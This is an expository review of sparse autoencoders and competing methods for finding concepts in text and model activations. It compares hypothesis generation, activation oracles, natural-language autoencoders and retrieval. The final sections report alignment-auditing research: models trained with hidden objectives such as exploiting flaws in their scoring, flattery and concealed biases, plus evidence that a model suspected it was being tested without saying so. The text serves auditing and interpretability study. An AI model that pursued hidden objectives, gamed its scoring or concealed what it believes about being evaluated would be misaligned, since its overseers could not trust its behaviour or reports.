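An embedding model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers. The researchers then train a TopK SAE on these vectors, using only the dataset they want to study. The dictionaries are small, with 288 features for headlines (from two SAEs combined), 1,024 for restaurant reviews and 4,096 for speeches in Congress. The headline dictionary has fewer features than the vector has numbers, so it is unlikely to be separating many superposed concepts. It works more like a clustering in which each text can belong to several groups.

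Next, a regression with an L1 penalty predicts the outcome from the feature values. The penalty sets most of the coefficients to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust it until 20 features remain. For each of these, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. The researchers collect three descriptions per feature and keep the one that best separates the two groups when GPT-4o-mini applies it.

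In the final check, GPT-4o-mini labels held-out texts for each of the 20 descriptions, and a second regression predicts the outcome from all the labels together, without using the SAE. A description counts as a significant finding if its p-value is below 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

Movva and colleagues also prove that an accurate description of a predictive feature must be predictive itself. They measure predictiveness by the separation S, the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the concept. For an outcome between 0 and 1,

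S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(concept absent), P(feature inactive))

The descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall, which here measure how well the description and the feature pick out the same texts. If precision and recall are both 0.84, and the concept and the feature are each absent from 95% of texts, δ is about 0.17. But 14 of the 15 significant headline concepts had a separation of 0.16 or less, so the guarantee is too weak to tell us much about them. The evidence for them comes mainly from the check on held-out texts.

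### What the rival methods found

The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that showed different visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same article. Each item is a pair of headlines for one article, and the task is to explain which got more clicks. The researchers also looked for concepts that predict a Yelp restaurant review's star rating or the party of a speaker in the 2005 to 2007 US Congress. They held out 4,400 headline pairs, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speech excerpts for checking.

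The HypotheSAEs paper compares its method with three others. BERTopic, a topic model, clusters embeddings and has a language model name the clusters. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome, then has a language model describe the network's units and revise the descriptions over ten rounds. HypoGeniC asks a language model for hypotheses based on labelled examples, then for new ones based on the examples that the old ones got wrong. Each method could propose 20 hypotheses per dataset.

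| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost on speeches | Time on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

With 60 tests at this threshold, we would expect about 0.15 significant results by chance, so nearly all of the 45 are probably real associations. The time for HypotheSAEs includes training the SAE. NLParam and HypoGeniC need a lot of compute because a language model has to label every training text for the hypotheses they consider, whereas an SAE computes all its features in one quick step.

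HypotheSAEs gains most on the headlines, where BERTopic has only one significant finding. This is probably because both headlines in a pair are about the same article, so a method that groups texts by subject will often put them in the same group, and the grouping then can't explain the difference in clicks. An SAE can represent a headline's subject and tone with separate features. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) combines the approaches by building topic models from SAE features.

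The researchers also tested whether each method could recover topics that people had already assigned. They marked Wikipedia articles from the five most common categories as positive and all others as negative, then asked each method for five hypotheses. HypotheSAEs identified the category of *Simpsons* episodes exactly, but described a category of battles since 1800 as historical battles in general. Its average F1 score against the assigned categories was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other methods. On bills from Congress, HypotheSAEs scored 0.67 and BERTopic 0.65, and BERTopic's descriptions matched the wording of the official topics more closely.

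Three researchers in computational science then rated the significant findings on headlines and speeches. By majority vote, they found 24 of HypotheSAEs' 30 findings helpful, 29 interpretable, and 23 both. BERTopic came second, with 7 of its 11 significant findings both helpful and interpretable. HypotheSAEs' advantage was more in the number of findings than in their quality, since about three quarters of its findings met both criteria, compared with nearly two thirds of BERTopic's.

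### How much of the lead comes from the SAE?

HypotheSAEs differs from its rivals in more than the SAE, so Movva and colleagues also ran their method without one. One version selected 20 numbers directly from the embedding and had GPT-4o describe them as if they were features. Another first compressed the embeddings with principal component analysis, and a third used the hidden units of a small network trained to predict the outcome. The best of these had 30 significant findings, compared with 45 for the full method and 24 for NLParam. The SAE's features were also easier to describe accurately, with an F1 score of 0.84 against 0.64 for the best alternative. This is good evidence that the SAE helps, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

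The comparison with language models is less convincing. Movva and colleagues used GPT-4o to describe the SAE features, but HypoGeniC generated its hypotheses with its default model, the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They tuned the size of the SAE and the choice of example texts for each dataset, and tried six minimum cluster sizes for BERTopic, but ran NLParam and HypoGeniC mostly on default settings. However, they allowed those two methods up to 50 times the cost and running time of HypotheSAEs, and gave them many more training examples than their developers had used.

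Counting findings also favours methods that produce near-duplicates. Six of HypotheSAEs' 15 findings about restaurant reviews concern bad staff or service, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff". A regression is supposed to penalise such overlap, but with 10,000 reviews even near-duplicates can each add a little predictive power. Merging those six into one would leave HypotheSAEs with 10 findings. BERTopic's 12 include two about poor service or rude staff, and merging them would leave 11. The lead on restaurants therefore depends on whether near-duplicates are counted separately, but the lead on headlines is too large for duplicates to explain.

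Asking for more hypotheses also lowers the share that are significant. When the researchers requested 100 hypotheses about the speeches instead of 20, that share fell from 75% to 33%. Overlap between hypotheses probably explains part of the drop, since each one has to predict something the other 99 don't to count as significant.

They used those 33 findings to test whether the SAE adds anything to counting phrases. Gentzkow and colleagues had earlier listed 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of Republican or Democratic speakers. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding the 33 findings raised it to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the findings remained significant after the regression accounted for the phrases. The SAE findings can also be easier to interpret. For example, the phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats, and the corresponding SAE finding,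 "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", shows why.

Still, the SAE finding most strongly associated with Republicans was a phrase, "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled the Senate at the time, and the majority usually handles its routine business, so the phrase probably reflects their role more than their politics. BERTopic found the same pattern. A later extension, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), lets researchers specify background factors to account for when selecting features. Someone studying these speeches could use it to compare only speakers with similar roles.

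For headlines, the researchers made a similar comparison with five hypotheses that Batista and Ross had generated with a language model and checked with human readers. Those five predicted which headline won with an AUC of 0.59, and adding the 15 SAE findings raised the AUC to 0.70. All 15 remained significant. The earlier study therefore missed a lot, but it had proposed only a third as many hypotheses.

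### Comparing many models' answers

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) uses a published SAE instead of training one for each dataset. The researchers run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire turns the activations into feature values. They keep each feature's highest value across the text, which gives 65,536 numbers per text, most of them zero. Most of the features have descriptions.

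A dictionary fixed in advance has a statistical advantage. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) points out that the SAE's original training can count as the step that generated the hypotheses. Because that step comes before anyone looks at the new dataset, researchers can use the number of features as the number of tests to correct for. The drawback is that someone else decided what is in the dictionary. About 4,000 of Goodfire's features had no available description, possibly because the company had removed many harmful ones. That could matter to anyone searching for harmful behaviour.

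To compare two datasets, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of texts in each that activate each feature, then subtract one share from the other. They take the 200 features with the largest differences, have a language model rewrite their descriptions, and summarise them into at most ten hypotheses. They tested the method on datasets with known differences, such as film genres. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the right answer, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for texts rewritten in different tones.

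Their two baselines had a language model compare the answers to each prompt and list the differences. One baseline then summarised the lists, and the other clustered them. The researchers used all three methods to look for differences between model families, between a model and its fine-tuned version, and between answers with and without a system prompt saying that the model was being evaluated or deployed. A language model then checked how often each proposed behaviour appeared.

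The SAE's hypotheses had larger average differences in frequency than those of either baseline. In the comparison of one model with nine others, a larger share of the SAE's hypotheses passed the check, and they covered more of what was distinctive about the model. In the other comparisons, the methods were about equal on both measures. One result was that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other models did, and invited further interaction 46 points more often.

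The baselines' instructions may explain part of the SAE's advantage when many models are compared. For each prompt, the language model had to list properties of the target model's answer that none of the other answers had. For example, a target model might ask a clarifying question in 40% of its answers, while nine other models each do so in 10%. If the models' choices are independent, all nine others avoid the question on only about 39% of prompts, so the language model could list this trait on only about 15% of prompts. The SAE method compares overall frequencies, so it would show a difference of 30 points. A language model that described each answer separately, and left the counting to a program, would not have this problem.

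The scoring also favours the SAE because it measures nearly the same difference in frequency that was used to select the SAE's features. Jiang and colleagues tested the hypotheses on the same answers they had used to generate them, so some of the differences may be smaller in new answers.

The SAE's cost advantage is easier to accept. The language-model baselines cost 2 to 8 times as much as the SAE, and the gap grows with the number of comparisons. To compare each of ten models with the other nine, a baseline has to read all ten sets of answers ten times. The SAE reads each set only once, because its feature values can be reused.

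### Unexpected combinations

Jiang and colleagues also searched for pairs of concepts that occur together for no obvious reason. They scored every pair of features by NPMI, a measure of co-occurrence, and kept pairs with high scores but unrelated descriptions. In one test, they added ten invented texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts at once found the combinations only some of the time, and its answers changed when the texts were in a different order.

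This kind of search needs careful checking because pairs can score highly by chance. A dictionary of this size has about two billion pairs of features, and two features that each fire on one text in 1,000 get the maximum score of 1 if they happen to fire on the same one. The researchers had a language model check which pairs truly occurred together in real collections of web text and internet comments. The SAE's pairs generally passed this check more often than those from a language model or a correlated topic model.

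The most interesting find was in the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open language model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote them. The researchers then gave Tulu 3 new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase too. It was more likely to do so when a problem had several parts and mentioned a character, and it sometimes did so for programming problems. The researchers' language-model baseline hadn't found this correlation. But simply counting repeated phrases would very likely have revealed the sentence, and the next step would have been to check which prompts led to it.

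SAE features can also group texts differently from ordinary embeddings. The researchers grouped 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time. The SAE features related to step-by-step reasoning, used alone, grouped them by style, such as solutions that use "first" and "then". The SAE groups weren't clearer, though. When a language model tried to assign each solution to a group using only the group descriptions, it was right for 55% to 75% of the solutions in each SAE group and 42% to 98% in each embedding group.

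### Two models and a stronger baseline

Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method and compared it with an adapted version of Jiang's SAE method, using the same Goodfire SAE. Neel Nanda contributed to both studies, so the groups were not really rivals.

For each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between two models' answers. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" fall into the same cluster. Gemini turns each cluster into one hypothesis, and the researchers drop any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model. They also changed the SAE method, giving the reading model the prompt as well as the answer, because an answer like "Yes, you should do it" is hard to interpret without the question.

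They then tested every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a language model judged which answer showed the behaviour more, or that neither did, without knowing what the hypothesis predicted. If the hypothesis was right on R prompts and wrong on W out of n,

frequency = (R + W) / n

accuracy = R / (R + W)

Jiang's score is roughly (R − W) / n, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Reporting frequency and accuracy separately avoids the false ties this combined score can produce.

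Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4, also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting it would be if true and on how abstract it was, and the researchers averaged the three models' ratings. A hypothesis about reasoning style, for example, would be rated as more abstract than one about punctuation. The researchers also recorded the share of hypotheses that passed a check on the original 1,000 prompts, which was usually higher for the language-model method.

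The experiments compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Gemma 2 9B with a version fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman, and the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with each other. The table gives some of the findings.

| Finding | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: gives harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
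| Qwen: gives harmful or unusual advice as a simple solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| Qwen: much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Qwen: makes up facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% | 3.33 | 5.0 |
| Gemma: shorter answers | Language model | 97.3% | 83.0% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma: shorter answers | SAE | 96.3% | 32.7% | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| Gemini: uses tables | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
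| Gemini: uses table characters | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| Gemini: more mathematical notation | SAE | 78.7% | 18.8% | 2.33 | 2.67 |

On average, the two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interest. The language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract, averaging 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE. The SAE was somewhat more accurate on Gemini, at 72.3% against 63.4%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

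The SAE arguably did better on the most important finding, Qwen's harmful advice. Its description applied to five times as many prompts and was nearly as accurate, and the raters found it more interesting. But this description covers advice that is counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or against best practice, and a description that joins several properties with "or" will apply more often.

The SAE method missed how much shorter the fine-tuned Qwen's answers had become, but it reported shorter answers for Gemma, apparently through a feature connected with the marker that ends a text. The language model also reported made-up facts in both fine-tuned models, and the SAE didn't. This makes sense, because a feature for falsehood would have to capture facts about the world as well as the text. Only the SAE explicitly reported the increase in mathematical notation in Gemini, and a direct count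 confirmed that the share of answers with equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

To find out why both methods missed the assumption that Gemma's user is a woman, Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the training had worked by asking what to wear to a wedding, then searched their dataset for prompts that could reveal the assumption, finding only 57 in 1,000. They sampled 200 answers to each from both versions of Gemma, and fewer than 7% assumed a woman in either version. A larger search, with 513 suitable prompts, also showed no significant difference. Only someone who already suspected the assumption would have known to write more prompts about clothing.

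For comparison, the researchers also looked for the tokens where the two Gemini versions' predictions differed most and had both versions continue from there. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as the symbols around equations, similar to many of the SAE's findings.

### Cheaper SAEs and better language models

Without the step that chooses among three descriptions, HypotheSAEs cost less than the topic model on the speeches ($0.15, against $0.19 for BERTopic) and still had 14 significant findings. The $0.15 excludes the cost of the graphics card, although training takes only minutes. Jiang's method is harder to set up because it needs a 70-billion-parameter model to read the texts, but its SAE is already trained.

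The case for SAEs also depended on language models being able to read only a few examples at a time, which Movva and colleagues gave as one reason for their design. By the time of Jiang's study, a baseline could read 1,000 short texts at once, though unreliably. Stronger models would presumably propose better hypotheses, but they would also describe SAE features better, so it isn't obvious which method would gain more.

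Movva and colleagues measured where their method loses predictive power, and the results suggest where a stronger language model could help. On restaurant reviews, most of the loss came from turning features into descriptions, which lowered the share of variation explained by 0.06. A better language model might recover some of that. On headlines, the biggest loss came from replacing the original embeddings with the full set of SAE features, which lowered the AUC for predicting clicks by 0.08. A larger SAE didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it. Better descriptions can't recover this loss, because the SAE features are missing some of the information that predicts clicks.

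On the speeches, the only loss came from keeping 20 of 4,096 features, which suggests that there was more to find. A user with a small budget could ask for more hypotheses and verify them. Whether to run a language model over the texts as well depends on how many verified findings each method makes that the other misses. Kempf and colleagues recommend SAEs for details such as formatting and language models for broader changes in behaviour, and suggest combining them. They give examples of what each method missed but don't count them.

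## Which methods find the most in model activations?

Kempf and colleagues trained a version of Gemma to assume that its user was a woman. Neither of their methods detected this, because the model's answers showed no sign of it. Finding such hidden assumptions requires searching the model's activations. The alternatives to SAEs for this search are older statistical methods, language models that describe activations in words, and looking up similar activations.

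### Directions, clusters and sums

Principal component analysis (PCA) returns the directions along which activations vary most, each at right angles to the others. K-means sorts activations into a preset number of groups and returns the average of each group. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF) rebuilds each activation as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by an amount that can't be negative. It resembles an SAE without a sparsity penalty. None of these methods needs labels, but as with an SAE, someone has to read examples afterwards to work out what each direction or group means.

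The earlier example with three concepts in a plane shows a limit of each method. PCA can return only two directions in a plane, so it can't give each of the three concepts its own direction. K-means puts each token in one group, even if the token contains two concepts. SemiNMF can return all three arrows, but nothing in it favours an explanation with one active concept over one with three.

Beattie and colleagues compared all of these methods with SAEs in their test on the object types in ADE20K. They fitted each method to DINOv3's activations for ImageNet, a large photo collection. DINOv3 splits an image into 256 patches, which play the same role as tokens in text.

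| Method | Reconstruction error | Active features per patch | Average precision | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.508 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 3% |
| PCA | 0.288 | 256 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 8% |
| SemiNMF | 0.298 | 256 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 8% |
| Basic SAE | 0.166 | 379 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 26% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.591 | 6.5 | 0.319 | 0.808 | 41% |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 0.207 | 64 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 58% |

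An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 means one no better than always guessing the average activation. Purity is the share of a feature's 16 strongest patches that show the same type of object. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once, so its first features have to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which pushes them towards general concepts.

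Even the basic SAE had more than twice the average precision of any older method. K-means beat it only on purity. Each of the 16,384 k-means clusters probably contains only a small part of one object type, such as one shade of sky. The patches in a cluster are then similar, but the cluster leaves out most of the sky. K-means might have done better with fewer clusters.

Beattie and colleagues say that SAEs didn't improve on the other methods' trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features. That was true of the basic SAE, which was more accurate than PCA but used more features per patch. The Matryoshka TopK SAE, however, was more accurate than PCA and used fewer features. The Matryoshka SAE without TopK reconstructed activations worse than k-means did, but it covered about 15 times as many object types. Reconstruction error is evidently a poor guide to which concepts a method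 recovers, much as held-out likelihood was for how readable a topic model's topics were.

The comparison has some gaps. Beattie and colleagues trained the basic SAE with 24 combinations of settings and used ADE20K's training labels to choose the best, but they tried only six sizes of PCA. They also didn't test a dictionary of random directions, which would have shown how much a method gains from having 16,384 chances to match each object. The image model also seems to matter as much as the method. The Matryoshka TopK SAE covered only 9% of object types on activations from a different image model, Perception Encoder.

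### Subtracting one model from another

To find out how further training changed a model, researchers can give the same prompt to the versions from before and after, then subtract:

δ = h(after) − h(before)

Here h is the activation at the same token and layer in each version. Most of what both versions compute about the prompt cancels out, so δ mainly contains what the training changed. The user doesn't have to name a concept, but δ is still a list of numbers that someone has to interpret.

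Julian Minder and colleagues published a method for this in 2025, the Activation Difference Lens. According to *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the method inserts δ into a prompt so that the model can describe it in words. It also steers the model with δ to see what the model writes about. Finding a good steering strength takes about 100 attempts.

Models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject are easy targets for this method because the training leaves readable traces in their activations. Karvonen and colleagues therefore mixed ordinary conversations into the training data of their test models. These conversations made up half of the data for the models trained to give bad financial, medical or sporting advice.

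### Describing activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about activations. The user writes a question, such as whether a film review is positive, and puts one placeholder token in front of it for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

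h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the hidden instructions given to a chatbot, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activation. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one high-end graphics card, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

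An oracle needs a question, and the question can influence the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian could say yes because the question makes it plausible. When the researchers rephrased a question to oracles they had trained, scores shifted by about 10% in either direction.

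Their own method doesn't use questions. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The first, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation h. The second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ without access to h. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close:

explained variance = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

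Here h̄ is the average activation. The trained NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), NLAs use ordinary English instead of an SAE's dictionary, so nobody has to label features afterwards.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers gradually began producing garbled text while the explained variance rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also added a penalty that discourages garbled text.

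NLAs helped researchers explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected the cause was faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and then found such examples in the training data.

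This is a real discovery, verified without the NLA. It is less clear how much the discovery depended on the NLA, because a Russian answer to an English prompt might lead anyone to check the training data for mismatched languages. In the CHIVE study, language models often guessed the published causes of odd behaviours from descriptions of the behaviours alone.

NLA descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, one description cited a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They generally found SAE features that supported the descriptions, but the descriptions were often more specific than the features.

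A description can also identify an activation without explaining it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar method by Chalnev, whose descriptions were distinctive enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better. A false but distinctive detail could help pick out an activation but be useless for classifying it.

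NLAs are sometimes used to look for a known concept that nobody has reliable labels for, the situation Marks considers most important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. They had a language model check the NLA's descriptions at 50 random tokens from each response for signs of this suspicion. More than 5% of responses showed such signs in 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% in ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those 10 evaluations, Claude never voiced the suspicion.

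Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made the test prompts more realistic, though some differences were within noise. They acknowledge that a probe might also work, but they didn't compare the two.

NLAs can also describe the difference between two models. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA trained on the original model explains nearly as much variance in lightly fine-tuned versions, so researchers don't need to train a new one for each version.

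### Looking up similar activations

In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), Balasubramanian and Feizi ask whether SAEs and activation oracles reveal anything that a search through their training data wouldn't. They compare a trained SAE to a "lossy database", because training compresses many activations into a fixed dictionary. Their method, HARP, keeps the activations and lets an AI agent search them.

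They took about 3,900 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, and ran them through Gemma 2 9B. For each of about 26 million tokens, they stored the activation with the surrounding text. The makers of the SAE they compared it with had used about a billion activations. The agent, which runs on GPT-4o mini, never sees the text behind the activation it has to explain. To find the main concepts in an activation a, it works as follows:

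1. It looks up about ten stored activations that are most similar to a and reads the text around each. The search ignores the ten directions along which activations vary most, because these say little about content.
2. It proposes a theme that the texts share, such as songs.
3. It averages the activations that fit the theme, subtracts the average of some that don't, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
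4. It removes that direction from the original activation: a′ = a − (a · u) u.
5. It looks up the activations most similar to a′. If songs still dominate, it tries other examples or removes three to five directions at once. If they have gone, it accepts the concept and looks for the next theme.

In one example, the agent found five concepts in an activation about music: song content, artists, charts and radio, visuals, and production credits.

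Removing one concept can also remove part of another. Suppose a = 3u + 2w, where u and w are unit vectors for songs and radio. If they are at right angles, removing u leaves 2w. If they overlap with u · w = 0.5, as related concepts may, removing u leaves 2w − u, which has length 1.73 instead of 2. This remainder has lost everything that radio shares with songs, so the next search may favour texts about radio that have nothing to do with music.

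Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on 200 summaries of bills from Congress and 200 short Wikipedia passages. They averaged the activations of all tokens in each passage, then used HARP, an SAE and an activation oracle separately to find its five main concepts. A language model scored how important each concept was to the passage and how many of the passage's main concepts the five covered. It scored them once against the passage itself and once against concepts that people had assigned to it.

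HARP had the highest scores for importance and coverage on both datasets. Its coverage was 1.9 times the SAE's and 1.6 times the oracle's. Near-duplicates of earlier concepts made up 24% of the oracle's later concepts for the bills and 31% for Wikipedia. The SAE rarely repeated concepts, but its descriptions were often vague.

### What the user has to name

The methods differ in how much the user needs to know beforehand.

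| Method | What the user supplies | What the user gets | Named concept needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, k-means, SemiNMF, SAE | Activations from many texts | Directions, groups or features to interpret | No |
| Activation differences | Two versions of a model, and prompts | Vectors to interpret | No |
| Natural-language autoencoder | One activation | A written description | No |
| HARP, finding main concepts | One activation and an indexed text collection | A list of concepts with directions | No |
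| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer | Usually |
| HARP, detecting a concept | A concept | A direction that detects it | Yes |
| Probe | Labelled texts | A direction that detects the concept | Yes |

An oracle is a borderline case because a user can ask it an open question, as Balasubramanian and Feizi did when they asked for main concepts. Such questions are unlike most of the oracle's training, which may be partly why it repeated itself.

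An SAE learns features without being given a named concept, but people often search those features for one. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that takes a request such as "Spanish", writes prompts with and without the concept, and tests which SAE features fire more in one group. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them. The agent can find a feature the user didn't know about, but only for a concept the user asked for.

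The same agent can also improve feature descriptions by proposing alternatives and testing them on new prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the revised descriptions beat the original for 79% of features. In one case, the original described knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and the revision added that the feature responds to informal French.

### Does training add anything to retrieval?

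Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained methods don't yet extract significant insights beyond what retrieval from their training data can recover. They also tested HARP on detecting and steering ten AxBench concepts. In detection, HARP had an AUC of 0.892, the oracle 0.877, and the SAE feature whose description defined the concept 0.704. When the negative examples were closely related texts, HARP scored 0.856, the oracle 0.756 and the SAE feature 0.693. HARP also steered better than the SAE, scoring 0.20 out of 2 against 0.02.

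But for these tasks, the agent writes 25 pairs of sentences with and without the concept instead of relying on retrieved texts. It then applies difference-in-means, which had already beaten SAEs at detection in AxBench. HARP used the same procedure to tell whether a fine-tuned model assumed its user was male or female, and was right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the oracle and 72% for the SAE. These results add to the evidence on known concepts, but we can learn little from them about whether retrieval can replace training.

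HARP relied mostly on retrieval in a test with 20 models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to hint at a secret word. It made a single search, and its agent guessed the word from the texts found. The agent was right 73% of the time, compared with 80% for the oracle and 51% for the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues had reported only 21% for their oracle on these models. They gave it activations from the whole prompt, whereas Balasubramanian and Feizi used one token and accepted related words, such as "music" for "song". Accepting related words suits HARP, because a search returns texts on a theme more readily than an exact word.

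The test of main concepts also relies on retrieval, but a reader could find its answers in the short passages themselves. The researchers didn't compare HARP with a language model that read the passages. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* states formally that a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only when the activations contain information that the transcript doesn't. This is true of the secret words but not of the subject of a bill.

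The same problem affects Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own scored evaluations, which they say a language model with the full text would probably pass easily. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a check for this. The researchers first ask Qwen3-8B directly about each hidden attribute, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English, using 32 wordings of the question.

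Averaging the activations may also have hurt the SAE. Suppose that, before negative values are set to zero, a feature's value is 10 on one token in ten and −5 on the rest. The average is −3.5, so the feature is inactive for the passage even though it fired on the relevant words. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by keeping each feature's highest value in the passage. Balasubramanian and Feizi chose the average because they wanted concepts that run through the whole passage, but only a few of the words in a bill about fisheries are about fish.

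The methods also received different help. HARP's agent could read the retrieved texts and take up to 25 steps, and its instructions included examples of suitable concepts, such as "Education" and "Warfare". For the SAE, a different model, GPT-5 nano, saw only the features' descriptions from Neuronpedia and had one attempt to answer. Better descriptions, like those from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, might have raised the SAE's score. A closer comparison would give HARP's agent the SAE features and the passages where they fire, and let it remove features one at a time.

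At first, HARP did badly on the bills because its index contained few legal documents. The researchers added a small set of them, none from the test, and the scores recovered. They rightly count this as an advantage, since an SAE would need retraining to cover a new subject. But HARP got a second attempt after they had seen it fail, and the other methods didn't. They also knew that the passages were bills, while someone looking for an unknown concept wouldn't know which documents were missing.

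SAEs also have an advantage in large searches because their features are the same for every text. A user can count how often each feature fires and test whether it predicts an outcome. HARP runs an agent for each activation and returns a list of concepts in whatever words the agent chooses, so a user would have to merge the lists from thousands of headlines before testing which concepts predict clicks.

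Balasubramanian and Feizi didn't test NLAs, which provide the clearest evidence that a trained method can find information missing from its training texts. In an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an NLA revealed a model's knowledge of a fictional study that wasn't in the NLA's training data. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so the knowledge was already in its weights. HARP doesn't have that knowledge built in, and its index would have contained the study only if someone had thought to add it.

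## Do sparse autoencoders help auditors find hidden behaviour?

The natural-language autoencoder revealed a model's knowledge of a fictional study during an audit, in which investigators search a model for deliberately hidden behaviour. Auditors don't know what is wrong with the model, so a tool that suggests where to look could be valuable even if it is often mistaken.

In the 2025 game that introduced this kind of test, three of four human teams identified a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored. Marks later said that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in that game.

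People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* had AI agents replay one, and found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. This result comes from one model with one hidden objective, and auditors can't search the training data if they don't have access to it.

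### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test tools on many models. They chose 14 behaviours and trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every answer. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or being sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation, appear only in the right context.

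Two of the four versions learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. The other two learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that had the behaviour. During the audits, the researchers told every model that it was PRISM-4.

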